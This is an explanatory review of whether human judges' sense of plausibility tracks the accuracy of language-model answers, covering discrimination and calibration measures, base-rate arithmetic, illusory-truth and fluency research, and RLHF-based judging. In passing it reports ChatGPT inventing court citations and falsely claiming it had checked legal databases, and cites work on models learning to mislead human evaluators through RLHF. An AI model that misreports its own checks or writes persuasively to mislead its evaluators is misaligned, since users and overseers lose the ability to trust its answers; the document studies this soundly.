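# Whether human judges' sense of plausibility tracks the accuracy of AI-generated answers

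## What the question asks and how a match is measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn the patterns of language from very large collections of writing and use them to produce text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people now ask about medicine, law, homework and computer code. The answers are usually clear and well organized, even when they are wrong. Few readers have a reliable answer to compare with, so most judge the model's answer by whether it seems right.

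In this report, a judge is anyone who decides whether a model's answer is right or good. Judges include ordinary users, specialists who review a model's advice in their own field, and graders whom AI companies pay to compare thousands of answers. A judge's sense of plausibility is her feeling, before any outside check, that an answer is right. Accuracy is whether the answer is correct. Researchers measure it against a reference answer that the study treats as correct, often called a "gold label". This report asks how closely judges' sense of plausibility tracks accuracy. The question matters to AI companies because they train models on judges' verdicts and compare models by judges' votes. Parts of it are older than chatbots. Philosophers have long argued over whether claims that fit together well are more likely to be true for that reason, and psychologists have measured how much the ease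 of reading a statement makes people believe it.

A sense of plausibility differs from a checked verdict. A judge who looks up the statute or runs the code may also call the answer right, but her verdict rests on what she checked. *Metacognitive Feelings* sets out a similar distinction that psychologists draw between metacognitive feelings, which arise automatically as the mind monitors its own work, and metacognitive judgements, which people reach by deliberate inference. Of the feelings psychologists have studied at length, the "feeling of rightness" is the closest to plausibility. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes experiments in which people gave the first answer that came to mind to a reasoning problem, then rated how certain they were that it was correct. Because those people were rating their own answers, the findings may not carry over unchanged to chatbot users, who rate answers they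 didn't produce.

Liking an answer is also different from thinking it correct. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one, but neither is the correct poem, whereas the question of who is president of the United States has a right answer. Plausibility can be compared with accuracy only on questions that have a right answer, and even there a judge may prefer the warmer of two answers while thinking both correct. Some researchers therefore ask about preference and correctness separately. The rating form in *Play Favorites* (2025) has one question on whether an answer contains enough detail and another on whether it is correct, with an option for judges who lack the information to tell. Asking separately does not guarantee that judges keep the two apart. Evaluators in *Plausibility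 as Failure* (2025) tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

### How researchers collect judgements

Researchers cannot observe a judge's sense of plausibility directly, so they record something the judge does. The simplest method is to ask whether an answer is right or wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people roughly three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to questions and its solutions to programming problems were correct, then scored the verdicts against reference answers. A verdict reached after ten minutes' work reflects both the judge's sense of plausibility and deliberate checking, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

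A confidence rating gives more information than a judge's decision to accept or reject an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question together with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how probable it was that the answer was correct. For trivia questions, they told participants not to look anything up, which keeps the rating close to a sense of plausibility. Ratings also let the researcher decide afterwards how high a rating must be to count as acceptance, and see how the results change with a different threshold.

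The third common format is a choice between two answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects many of these choices. As Han and Kim explain in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a user sends one request, two anonymous systems respond, and the user votes for one of them, a tie, or "both bad". The vote doesn't show whether either answer is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, perhaps because it is clearer or less incorrect. So the choice bears directly on accuracy only when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

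Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to train a language model. Developers first use many judges' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model.

### Four outcomes, and the rates that follow from them

When a judge marks answers as right or wrong, each answer falls into one of four groups: right and accepted, right and rejected, wrong and accepted, or wrong and rejected. The base rate is the share of all answers that are right. The judge's false acceptance rate (papers usually say "false positive rate") is the share of wrong answers she accepts.

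*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, reports figures for all four groups, although its grader was a language model and human verdicts served as the reference. Of every 100 answers, the grader accepted 61.2 right ones and 0.9 wrong ones, and it rejected 10.8 right ones and 27.1 wrong ones. The base rate of right answers was therefore 72%. The false acceptance rate was 0.9 out of the 28 wrong answers, or about 3%. The same 0.9 is under 1% of all answers and 1.4% of accepted ones, so readers cannot interpret "the error rate" unless they know the denominator. The overall agreement of 88.3% also does not show that the grader erred mostly by being too strict, since nearly all its mistakes were rejections of right answers.

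Discrimination is how well a judge's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. For a judge who only accepts or rejects, it shows as the gap between two rates: how often she accepts right answers and how often she accepts wrong ones. If the rates are equal there is no discrimination, however high or low both of them are. For confidence ratings the usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the chance that the judge gave the right one the higher rating, with ties counting half:

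$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $C$ is the judge's confidence. The measure is 0.5 when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 when every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one.

The name comes from a graph, which an example from radiology illustrates. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, used one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients, 51 of them abnormal and 58 normal, on a scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". If only "definitely abnormal" counts as calling an image abnormal, the reader flagged 33 of the 51 abnormal images and 2 of the 58 normal ones. If "probably abnormal" counts as well, the figures are 44 and 13. Only the threshold differs between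 the two cases. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the curve, and the area under it was 0.893. Hanley and McNeil showed that this area equals the share of all 2,958 abnormal–normal pairs that the reader ranked correctly, again counting ties as half. Showing the reader such pairs and asking which image was abnormal would measure the same quantity, so ratings and two-way choices can measure the same ability, provided that each pair has one item of each kind.

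An ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness would be a simpler measure, but it is also affected by response biases, such as a habit of giving high ratings to everything (Fleming and Lau, *How to measure metacognition*, 2014).

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which she gives 80% confidence turn out right, about 60% of those to which she gives 60%, and so on for each level. To put a figure on how far she falls short, Steyvers and colleagues sort the ratings into bins, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of ratings in it:

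$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

This is the expected calibration error: $N$ is the number of ratings, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and zero is perfect.

Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give a simple example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. If a source is right 60% of the time, confidence of 0.6 in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. They are writing about models' confidence in their own answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. A judge can also discriminate perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If she gives 99% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, her AUC is 1, but her confidence in the wrong answers is far too high.

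### A worked example

Suppose one judge, Ruth, accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and another, Nora, accepts 90% of both. Each reads 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time and 1,000 from a model that is right half the time.

| Judge and base rate | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
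| Ruth, 90% | 855 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 93% |
| Ruth, 50% | 475 | 300 | 25 | 200 | 61% |
| Nora, 90% | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Nora, 50% | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Ruth judges the same way in both of her rows. Her sense of plausibility seems excellent with the better model and rather poor with the weaker one only because the models differ. Nora can't tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts nine in ten effectively at random, yet 90% of the answers she accepts from the better model are right.

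The general formula makes the reason plain. Write $b$ for the base rate, $a$ for the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ for her false acceptance rate. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{b\,a}{b\,a + (1-b)\,f}$$

and if $a = f$ the whole fraction reduces to $b$. So "answers that seem right usually are" can be a true sentence about a judge who contributes nothing. What she contributes is the distance from the base rate, and for Ruth that is about 3 percentage points with the better model and 11 with the weaker one. Her rejections are more informative than her acceptances here. Only 10% of the better model's answers are wrong, but 40 of the 85 that she rejects are.

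Counting correct verdicts does not help much either. With the better model, Ruth judges 895 of 1,000 answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 900 correctly.

A judge may find nearly all correct answers plausible, but that does not mean nearly all the answers the judge finds plausible are correct. Doctors and patients make a similar mistake with medical tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate cancer test that is positive for about 86% of men with the disease, which does not mean that a man who tests positive almost certainly has it. The two probabilities can differ widely when the base rate is low. In an example from *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a test detects 90% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people.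 About 82% of its positive results are correct if half the population has the condition, but only about 19% are if one person in twenty has it.

The example assumes that Ruth's two rates stay the same when the model changes. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* explains that the corresponding assumption in medicine holds only if nothing besides the patient's true condition affects the test result. The assumption is doubtful for judges of language models. A model that is right 90% of the time presumably no longer makes the more obvious mistakes, and those that remain could be harder to spot, in which case Ruth would accept more than 60% of them.

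The base rate also depends on which questions the model is asked. Steyvers and colleagues chose 336 trivia questions to spread the model's confidence evenly from low to high, and the model answered 63% of them correctly. The same model's base rate could be quite different in ordinary use, and the share of plausible answers that are right would rise or fall with it.

### Telling answers apart, ranking models, and average confidence

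The claim that human judgement tracks the accuracy of AI answers could mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The most demanding version of the claim is that judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones when all the answers come from a single model. This ability is called discrimination, and a user needs it when she has one answer in front of her. Ruth has some of it. Her AUC, counting ties as half, is $(1 + 0.95 - 0.60)/2$, or about 0.68.

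Another claim is that judges rank models in order of accuracy. This can be much easier than spotting individual mistakes, because averaging over many answers removes a lot of error. Ruth accepts 91.5% of the better model's answers and 77.5% of the weaker one's, so after enough answers she will rank the two correctly, although she lets most individual mistakes through. Han and Kim saw a similar effect when they had five language models re-grade 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine systems. One grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed only weakly with the human voters on single comparisons (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the ranking based on its verdicts put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes did. Averaging does not always produce such close agreement, and another grader, GPT-6 Luna, matched the human order on only 21 of the 36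 pairs. These results are limited as evidence about people, because the graders were models and were compared against human preference. As Han and Kim say, closeness to the voters does not show that a grader's verdicts were more correct.

Ranking can also fail where discrimination holds. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and Ruth, judging at her usual rates, accepts 84.5% of its answers. A second model is right only 60% of the time but writes more persuasively, so she accepts 98% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, or 90.8% overall. The less accurate model therefore ranks higher, even though Ruth accepts right answers more often than wrong ones from each model.

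The weakest claim is that judges' average confidence roughly matches the accuracy of the answers. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* counts people as calibrated if they believe they got 75% of a set of items correct and did get 75% correct. This is a sensible check on whether people trust a source too much overall, but it is a weaker test than calibration at each level of confidence. A judge might give 90% confidence to half of a model's answers, of which 50% are right, and 40% confidence to the other half, of which 80% are right. Her average confidence and the model's accuracy would both be 65%, even though she was more confident in the less accurate half.

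### Why reference answers can be wrong

All of these measures treat the reference answer as correct, but people who checked answer keys written by experts have found errors in them.

Even with a reliable answer key, someone must decide whether a free-text answer matches it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two raters scored 235 responses with the correct answers supplied, and agreed on 95.7% of them. When Steyvers and colleagues scored their 336 trivia answers both automatically and by hand, the two methods agreed on 97%. The remaining disagreements tend to come from answers that are hard to judge rather than from carelessness. For instance, the grading model in *Beyond Case Law* sometimes marked an answer wrong because it was consistent with the official one but less specific. A human rater would accept such an answer, and either policy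 is defensible.

Some studies have no answer key and use a person's verdict as the reference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that humans can assess whether a response is correct, and takes their verdict as the true label. This is reasonable for correcting a grading model's errors, but it cannot show whether people's sense of plausibility tracks accuracy, because it treats people as right by definition. A single vote is an especially unreliable reference. In comparisons where three of Han and Kim's grading models each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The models may share a bias, or the voter may have picked the worse answer, and one vote per comparison is not enough to tell which.

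Random errors in the answer key make judges look worse than they are, especially when the model is accurate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 90% right, the key mislabels 5% of the answers at random, and the judge makes no mistakes. The key marks 45 of the 900 right answers and 95 of the 100 wrong ones as wrong. The judge correctly accepts the 45, so her measured false acceptance rate is 45 out of 140, or 32%. If the model were right half the time, the same key error rate would give her a false acceptance rate of 5%. Errors that judges share with the key's author make judges look better than they are. If both hold the same misconception, their shared mistake counts as a correct acceptance.

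## The case that a sense of plausibility is evidence of accuracy

People check very little of what they read. They go by whether a claim seems right, and most of them get through the day without believing much nonsense. The most favourable view of a judge's sense of plausibility starts from this success. On this view, the feeling that an answer is right draws on everything the judge has learned, including much that she couldn't put into words, so it is evidence even when she can't explain it. To count as evidence, the feeling only has to accompany right answers more often than wrong ones.

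Research on news supports the view well. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.60 for true items and 0.36 for false ones. After weighting, the gap was 1.12 standard deviations, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in the same direction. Participants in such experiments report relying on intuition and tacit knowledge, so their ratings are probably close to a sense of plausibility. Readers were more doubtful of news that went against their own political side, but the gap between their ratings of true and false items did not change detectably.

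Pfänder and Altay also give a reason for caution about other settings. People do no better than chance at detecting lies, because most of the cues they use are unreliable. False news is easier to detect because it tends to be more sensational and surprising than true news. The same person may therefore discriminate well in one setting and not at all in another, depending on whether the falsehoods differ from the truths in a way she can sense. So the case for plausibility depends on whether the things that make a statement feel plausible are correlated with accuracy. Of these, psychologists have concentrated on how easily a reader takes in a statement and how well it fits with what she knows.

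### Ease of reading and repetition

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists what people consider when they evaluate a claim: whether it fits with other things they know, is consistent with itself, has evidence behind it, is accepted by other people and comes from a credible source. People can check these one by one or go by how smoothly the claim reads. The shortcut has some basis, because material is easier to process when it is coherent and agrees with what they believe, or when it is familiar. But people notice the ease without noticing where it comes from. In one of Schwarz's examples, readers expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when the instructions were in a hard-to-read font.

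The best-known evidence that ease affects belief comes from repetition. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave college students 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and had them rate their confidence in the truth of each. Most of the students would not have known whether the statements were correct. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of repeated opinions, cites a true statement that when a man in Malaysia goes to jail for drunkenness his wife goes too, and a false one that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The students attended three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session while others appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

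Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies of this effect. They compared people's ratings of a statement at the second encounter with their ratings at the first, and they compared ratings of repeated statements with ratings of new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, report the earlier team's figures as 0.39 standard deviations for the first comparison and about 0.5 for the second. Their own analysis covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak or null results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this gave an estimate of 0.37. The effect is small and varies a good deal from study to study, but it has held up even when researchers gave participants an incentive to be accurate.

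Repetition could raise belief in a statement for reasons other than making it easier to process. A student might remember seeing the statement before and count that in its favour. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, separate this deliberate recollection from the automatic rise in fluency that repetition also brings. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, had earlier tested fluency without repetition. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements each about cities and countries, such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white background in highly visible colours (blue and red) or moderately visible ones (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true more often. The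 difference was about 0.13 standard deviations, much less than repetition usually produces, although some later experiments with colour contrast found far larger effects.

None of these experiments shows that people are wrong to use ease as a cue, because the experimenters removed any connection between ease and truth, either by repeating true and false statements alike or by assigning colours without regard to truth. Under those conditions, ease can only make people accept more statements of both kinds, which raises the false acceptance rate. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) modelled each decision as a build-up of evidence towards "true" or "false", and found that part of the effect was a bias towards answering "true". It also found signs that repetition made evidence for "true" build up faster when reading time was counted as part of the decision.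 These experiments can't settle how often ease and truth go together outside the laboratory.

### When ease is evidence of truth

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, take up that question with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Let $T$ mean that a statement is true and $F$ that it reads fluently. In terms of odds, the theorem says

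$$\frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(\neg T \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(F \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}$$

The last fraction is the odds that the statement is true before anyone considers how it reads. Fluency raises those odds only if the fraction before it is greater than 1, that is, if

$$P(F \mid T) > P(F \mid \neg T)$$

Fluency is evidence that a statement is true only if true statements are fluent more often than false ones. If both are fluent equally often, fluency is not evidence either way, and if false statements are fluent more often, fluency is a reason for doubt.

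Suppose 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones read fluently. In a collection where half the statements are true, a statement that reads fluently has a 60% chance of being true, and one that doesn't has a 40% chance. If 90% of the collection is true, those chances are about 93% and 86%, so fluency is still informative.

Several psychologists, including Reber and Unkelbach, expect the condition to hold in everyday life, for two reasons. People mostly try to say what they believe to be true, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones. Because of the second reason, the true version can feel the most familiar even when most of what people read is wrong. Suppose a reader comes across the year of a battle 100 times, and 40 of the mentions are correct while the other 60 are spread evenly over twenty wrong years. She sees the right year 40 times and each wrong year only three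 times, so the right year will feel the most familiar. The argument fails when people make the same mistake. If 60 of the 100 mentions gave the same wrong year, that year would feel more familiar than the right one.

Reber and Unkelbach combine the theorem with a reliable-process account of justification, in which a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows why. This account suits a feeling like fluency, because people who rely on fluency can rarely say what they are relying on. It also means that the same habit can be justified in one environment and unjustified in another.

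But a process can be reliable without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Nora, who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, still forms mostly true beliefs when she reads an accurate model. One could call her process reliable in that case, but her feeling about a particular answer is no evidence of whether it is right. The inequality is the stricter test, and the one that matters to someone judging a single answer. For a language model, it requires the model's right answers to read more smoothly than its wrong ones.

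### How people learn what ease means

If people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two have gone together in their experience, different experience should change the habit. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this in three experiments. The first confirmed that people judge statements truer when they are easier to process. In the second, participants first trained by judging statements with obvious answers, such as the claim that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and learned after each one whether they were correct. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours. Participants then judged difficult statements without feedback and were more likely to call the faint ones true.

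In the third experiment, participants learned from colour contrast that easier-to-read statements were more likely to be false. They then applied this rule to repetition, another source of ease, and judged new statements truer than ones they had seen before. They seem to have learned something about ease in general, since a rule about colours alone would not apply to repetition.

Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found a limit to this flexibility. They tried to train people out of linking ease with truth, using either repetition or colour contrast, and the link was harder to reverse with repetition. One possible explanation is that people have a lifetime's experience of repetition accompanying truth, but not of print colour doing so, which makes the link with repetition harder to undo in a short training session. The first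 of their two experiments had only 45 participants, mostly female university students, so the result needs more support.

People also interpret the same ease of processing differently depending on what they are asked. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* argues that the finding in its title fits an ecological account, in which people interpret repetition according to what it has been associated with in their environment. If ease simply made everything seem better, repeated information should not have seemed more fake.

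These experiments don't prove that people originally acquired the habit through feedback, since a person could presumably also unlearn an inborn tendency. They do make the favourable view more attractive, because they show that people can correct how they use the cue, though how well they do so depends on the feedback they get. Unkelbach's participants found out within seconds whether each judgement was right. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code gets similar feedback, but someone who asks about a medieval treaty may never find out that the answer was wrong, in which case she will go on trusting answers that are easy to read as much as before.

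### Fit with what the judge already knows

Plausibility must involve more than ease. Chang (2019), in *Is the Plausibility Account of the Illusion of Truth Effect Plausible?*, asks how people so quickly reject the claim that Elvis Presley is alive and living in Greensboro, North Carolina, without a particular fact that refutes it. Another example is the claim that coffee is a popular drink in Trinidad, which seems likely even to someone who knows nothing about coffee there. Chang proposes that people rapidly compare a statement with whatever relevant knowledge comes to mind, and believe it to the extent that it fits. On this account, repetition makes a statement more believable partly through the same comparison, because the best match for a statement is often the same statement, read recently.

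Two experiments support the idea. In the first, participants read sentences that used much the same words as a later statement but contradicted it. This lowered their ratings of the statement's truth, whereas familiar wording alone should have raised them. In the second, Chang had people rate the plausibility of each proposition in a statement. The rating of the least plausible proposition predicted judgements of truth better than any measure of response time did. Response times are an imperfect measure of felt ease, so the comparison may somewhat understate the influence of fluency.

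Ease and fit are also hard to separate, because a claim is easier to process when it agrees with what a person already believes. The referential theory, which Ye and colleagues discuss alongside the fluency account, holds that a statement seems true when it calls up coherent ideas from the reader's memory, and that repeating the statement strengthens the links among those ideas.

A claim's fit with a judge's other beliefs is good evidence of its accuracy if those beliefs are mostly right. A nurse who reads that a common painkiller has a maximum daily dose of 40 grams will feel that something is wrong before she remembers the correct figure. This is the best argument for trusting plausibility, because it explains how a person can judge a claim she has never seen before. The research on news supports this argument, insofar as readers who lacked the particular facts could still use a general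 sense of how the world works.

Knowledge protects people less than this suggests. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, repeated statements to students and assessed what the students knew, using norms for how widely each fact is known and a test after the experiment. Repetition raised belief even in statements that the students knew enough to reject. In a second experiment, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how often people relied on knowledge and how often on fluency. They found that people sometimes relied on fluency even when they had the relevant knowledge, which they call "knowledge neglect". However, Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements. So an expert's knowledge may help her only if something prompts her to use it, and an answer that reads smoothly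 does little to prompt her.

Another finding is more damaging to the argument from fluency because it concerns the Bayes condition itself. In five experiments with 712 participants, psychologists tested whether true information feels easier to process. When people knew whether the information was true, they found true statements easier to read than false ones, and correct sums easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. But true statements were no easier to read when people did not know whether they were true. The reader's belief that a statement was true made it feel easy.

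A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let $B$ mean that the judge already believes a statement. Suppose that a statement she believes reads fluently with probability $g$, that one she doesn't believe reads fluently with the lower probability $h$, and that its actual truth makes no further difference. Then

$$P(F \mid T) - P(F \mid \neg T) = (g - h)\,\bigl[P(B \mid T) - P(B \mid \neg T)\bigr]$$

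The bracketed term measures how well her beliefs separate true statements from false ones. Because $g - h$ can't be more than 1, the difference in fluency is never larger than the difference in belief, and is usually smaller. Suppose $g = 0.7$, $h = 0.3$, and a judge believes 80% of the true statements in her own field and 20% of the false ones. She will find 62% of the true statements fluent and 38% of the false ones. In a field where she believes half of each, both figures are 50%, so ease of reading gives her no evidence about which statements are true.

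On these assumptions, fluency only weakly reflects what the judge already believes, so it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot a question because she doesn't know the answer. The assumptions may be too strict, because a person can meet the correct version of a fact many times without forming a definite belief about it, and that familiarity could make the correct answer seem more plausible. The statements of unknown truth in the experiments may have been ones that nobody had come across. Even so, the favourable view now rests mainly on how well an answer fits with what the judge knows. Her sense of plausibility can be good evidence if she has sound knowledge surrounding the question, but it is hard to see what would connect it to the truth if she has none.

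### Human ratings of models and their benchmark scores

The experiments so far used trivia, headlines and sums. For AI answers, one test is whether the models people rate highly also do well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that mostly have known answers. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for four chat models from Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family. The models differed mainly in size, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

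More than 2,000 paid judges compared each model's responses with those of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind an early version of ChatGPT. The comparisons covered 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, on topics from factual questions and computer code to recipes and rewording a sentence. At least three judges rated each comparison on a 1-to-7 preference scale. The researchers averaged each model's scores for each kind of task, then correlated those averages with the models' results on 160 benchmarks.

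Most of the correlations were strongly positive. Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions, were among the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with human preference, so people broadly preferred the models that answered more factual questions correctly. One would expect this if judges' preferences partly reflect accuracy, and it would be surprising if their sense of plausibility played no part.

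The exceptions are a problem for the favourable view because one of them is closely related to the question at issue. Human ratings of open question answering did not correlate with most benchmarks, which surprised Schaeffer and colleagues because several of the benchmarks test that skill. Ratings on prompts designed to draw out dishonest answers, and on harmful and safety-related prompts, correlated negatively with most benchmark scores. The researchers suggest that more capable models may go wrong more easily on such prompts, or that the safety benchmarks are poor.

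Four models are also very few for a correlation. With four points, a coefficient has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and two unrelated measures would put four models in the same order about once in 24 tries. Using 160 benchmarks doesn't solve this, since they all measure the same four models. Those models differ mainly in size, so any two things that improve with size will correlate. If larger models both know more and write more clearly, judges who responded only to the writing would produce the same pattern. In addition, the judges were asked which response they preferred, and preferring one minestrone recipe to another is little evidence that it is more accurate.

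This evidence supports only one of the claims set out earlier, that human judgements averaged over thousands of comparisons can rank models roughly by accuracy. The case was also an easy one, since the largest model was ten times the size of the smallest. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether judges could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, or whether the judges' confidence matched the model's accuracy.

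## The case that it fails for AI answers, and the case that it depends on the judge

Most of the evidence for trusting a sense of plausibility comes from statements that people wrote. Someone who writes clearly and in detail about kidney disease has usually studied it, so readers who have learned to trust such writing judge accuracy fairly well. Several philosophers and computer scientists think this trust fails with language models, because a model can write clearly and in detail about anything, including things it gets wrong. Psychologists who study expert intuition would say that the value of a reader's sense of plausibility depends mainly on whether she has had a chance to learn what right and wrong answers look like in that subject.

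### Five ways to decide whether to believe a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) asks how a reader should decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer without confirming it elsewhere. He uses "trust" to mean only taking a source at its word, as he does when an online shop's website lists an item as out of stock. He considers five methods that people use to evaluate claims they find online and argues that none of them readily works for chatbots.

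One method is to go by authority, accepting claims from established sources and discounting disreputable ones. Magnus denies that a chatbot can be an authority, because it has no concern for whether its sentences are true. In his example, a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. A human clerk would have known whether she had looked, but the chatbot produced its assurance the same way it had produced the citations.

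The method closest to a sense of plausibility is what Magnus calls "plausibility of style". A reader who knows little physics can still notice that a writer uses the terms as physicists do, and Magnus thinks this is some reason to believe the writer. He borrows a distinction from Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a subject, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do work in it. A few people pick up the language without much of the substance, but most people learn to write like physicists by studying physics, so the two kinds of expertise usually go together. A language model is trained to produce text that resembles what experts have written, so Magnus concludes that its answers will have an expert's style whether or not they are true.

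Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of people who know physics can write a convincing paragraph about neutrinos, and only 2% of people who don't can. A convincing paragraph then makes the odds that its writer knows physics 40 times higher. If a chatbot writes a convincing paragraph whether its facts are right or wrong, the paragraph's style doesn't change the odds that the facts are right.

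Style mostly helps readers tell which human writers know their subject, which is useful online, where some do and others don't. But a physicist's mistakes sound as much like physics as her correct statements do. When one model writes every answer, style can help readers only if it differs between the model's right answers and its wrong ones.

Magnus next considers the "sniff test", in which people judge an answer by whether what it says is plausible. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. In one exchange, it answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the label that Popper and Lewis are wrong. The test can therefore expose a bad answer, but Magnus denies that passing it is a reason to believe an answer. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible,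 the assertion is itself some evidence for it, because people usually say when they are guessing. Magnus thinks a chatbot's confident or timid wording has no connection with the claim it accompanies.

This can't be quite right, because if failing the test makes an answer less likely to be correct, passing it must make the answer more likely to be correct. But the increase may be very small. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge's sniff test rejects 40 of the 200 wrong answers and 8 of the 800 right ones. Her rejections are informative, since 83% of the answers she rejects are wrong. But if she accepted every answer, 80% would be right, and the test raises that only to 83%. So Magnus is nearly right about a judge who catches only the absurd mistakes. Passing the test would be much stronger evidence if the judge caught most mistakes.

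Another method is to test a source on topics one already knows and, if it does well, trust it on others. Magnus calls this calibration, by which he does not mean the match between confidence and accuracy. The method works for ordinary sources because their reliability is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's knowledge does. A chatbot's reliability is more uneven. ChatGPT could answer Magnus's questions about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in philosophy, quite well, then go badly wrong about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. When he asked about the thesis first, it answered that it had no information. The test may also favour the chatbot, because what readers already know is often what many people have written about, which gives a model more text to learn from.

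The last method is to consult several sources and believe only what more than one supports. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. A reader who consults traditional sources as well may not need the chatbot at all.

Magnus doesn't claim to prove that nobody can trust a chatbot, since there may be other methods and people can combine them. He tried the James–Rudner–Douglas example on ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and a newer system might handle it easily. That would make the example obsolete without answering his point about style, because a better model's remaining mistakes could still be as well written as its correct answers.

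### Plausible language in place of judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. A search engine lists documents for the reader to compare, while a chatbot gives her one finished answer, so she can feel that she knows something without having weighed any evidence. They add that people treat both fluency and a confident tone as signs of credibility, and cite a mock-trial study in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. Since chatbots often sound fluent and confident even when they are wrong, they expect an "illusion of veracity", in which answers seem more accurate than they are.

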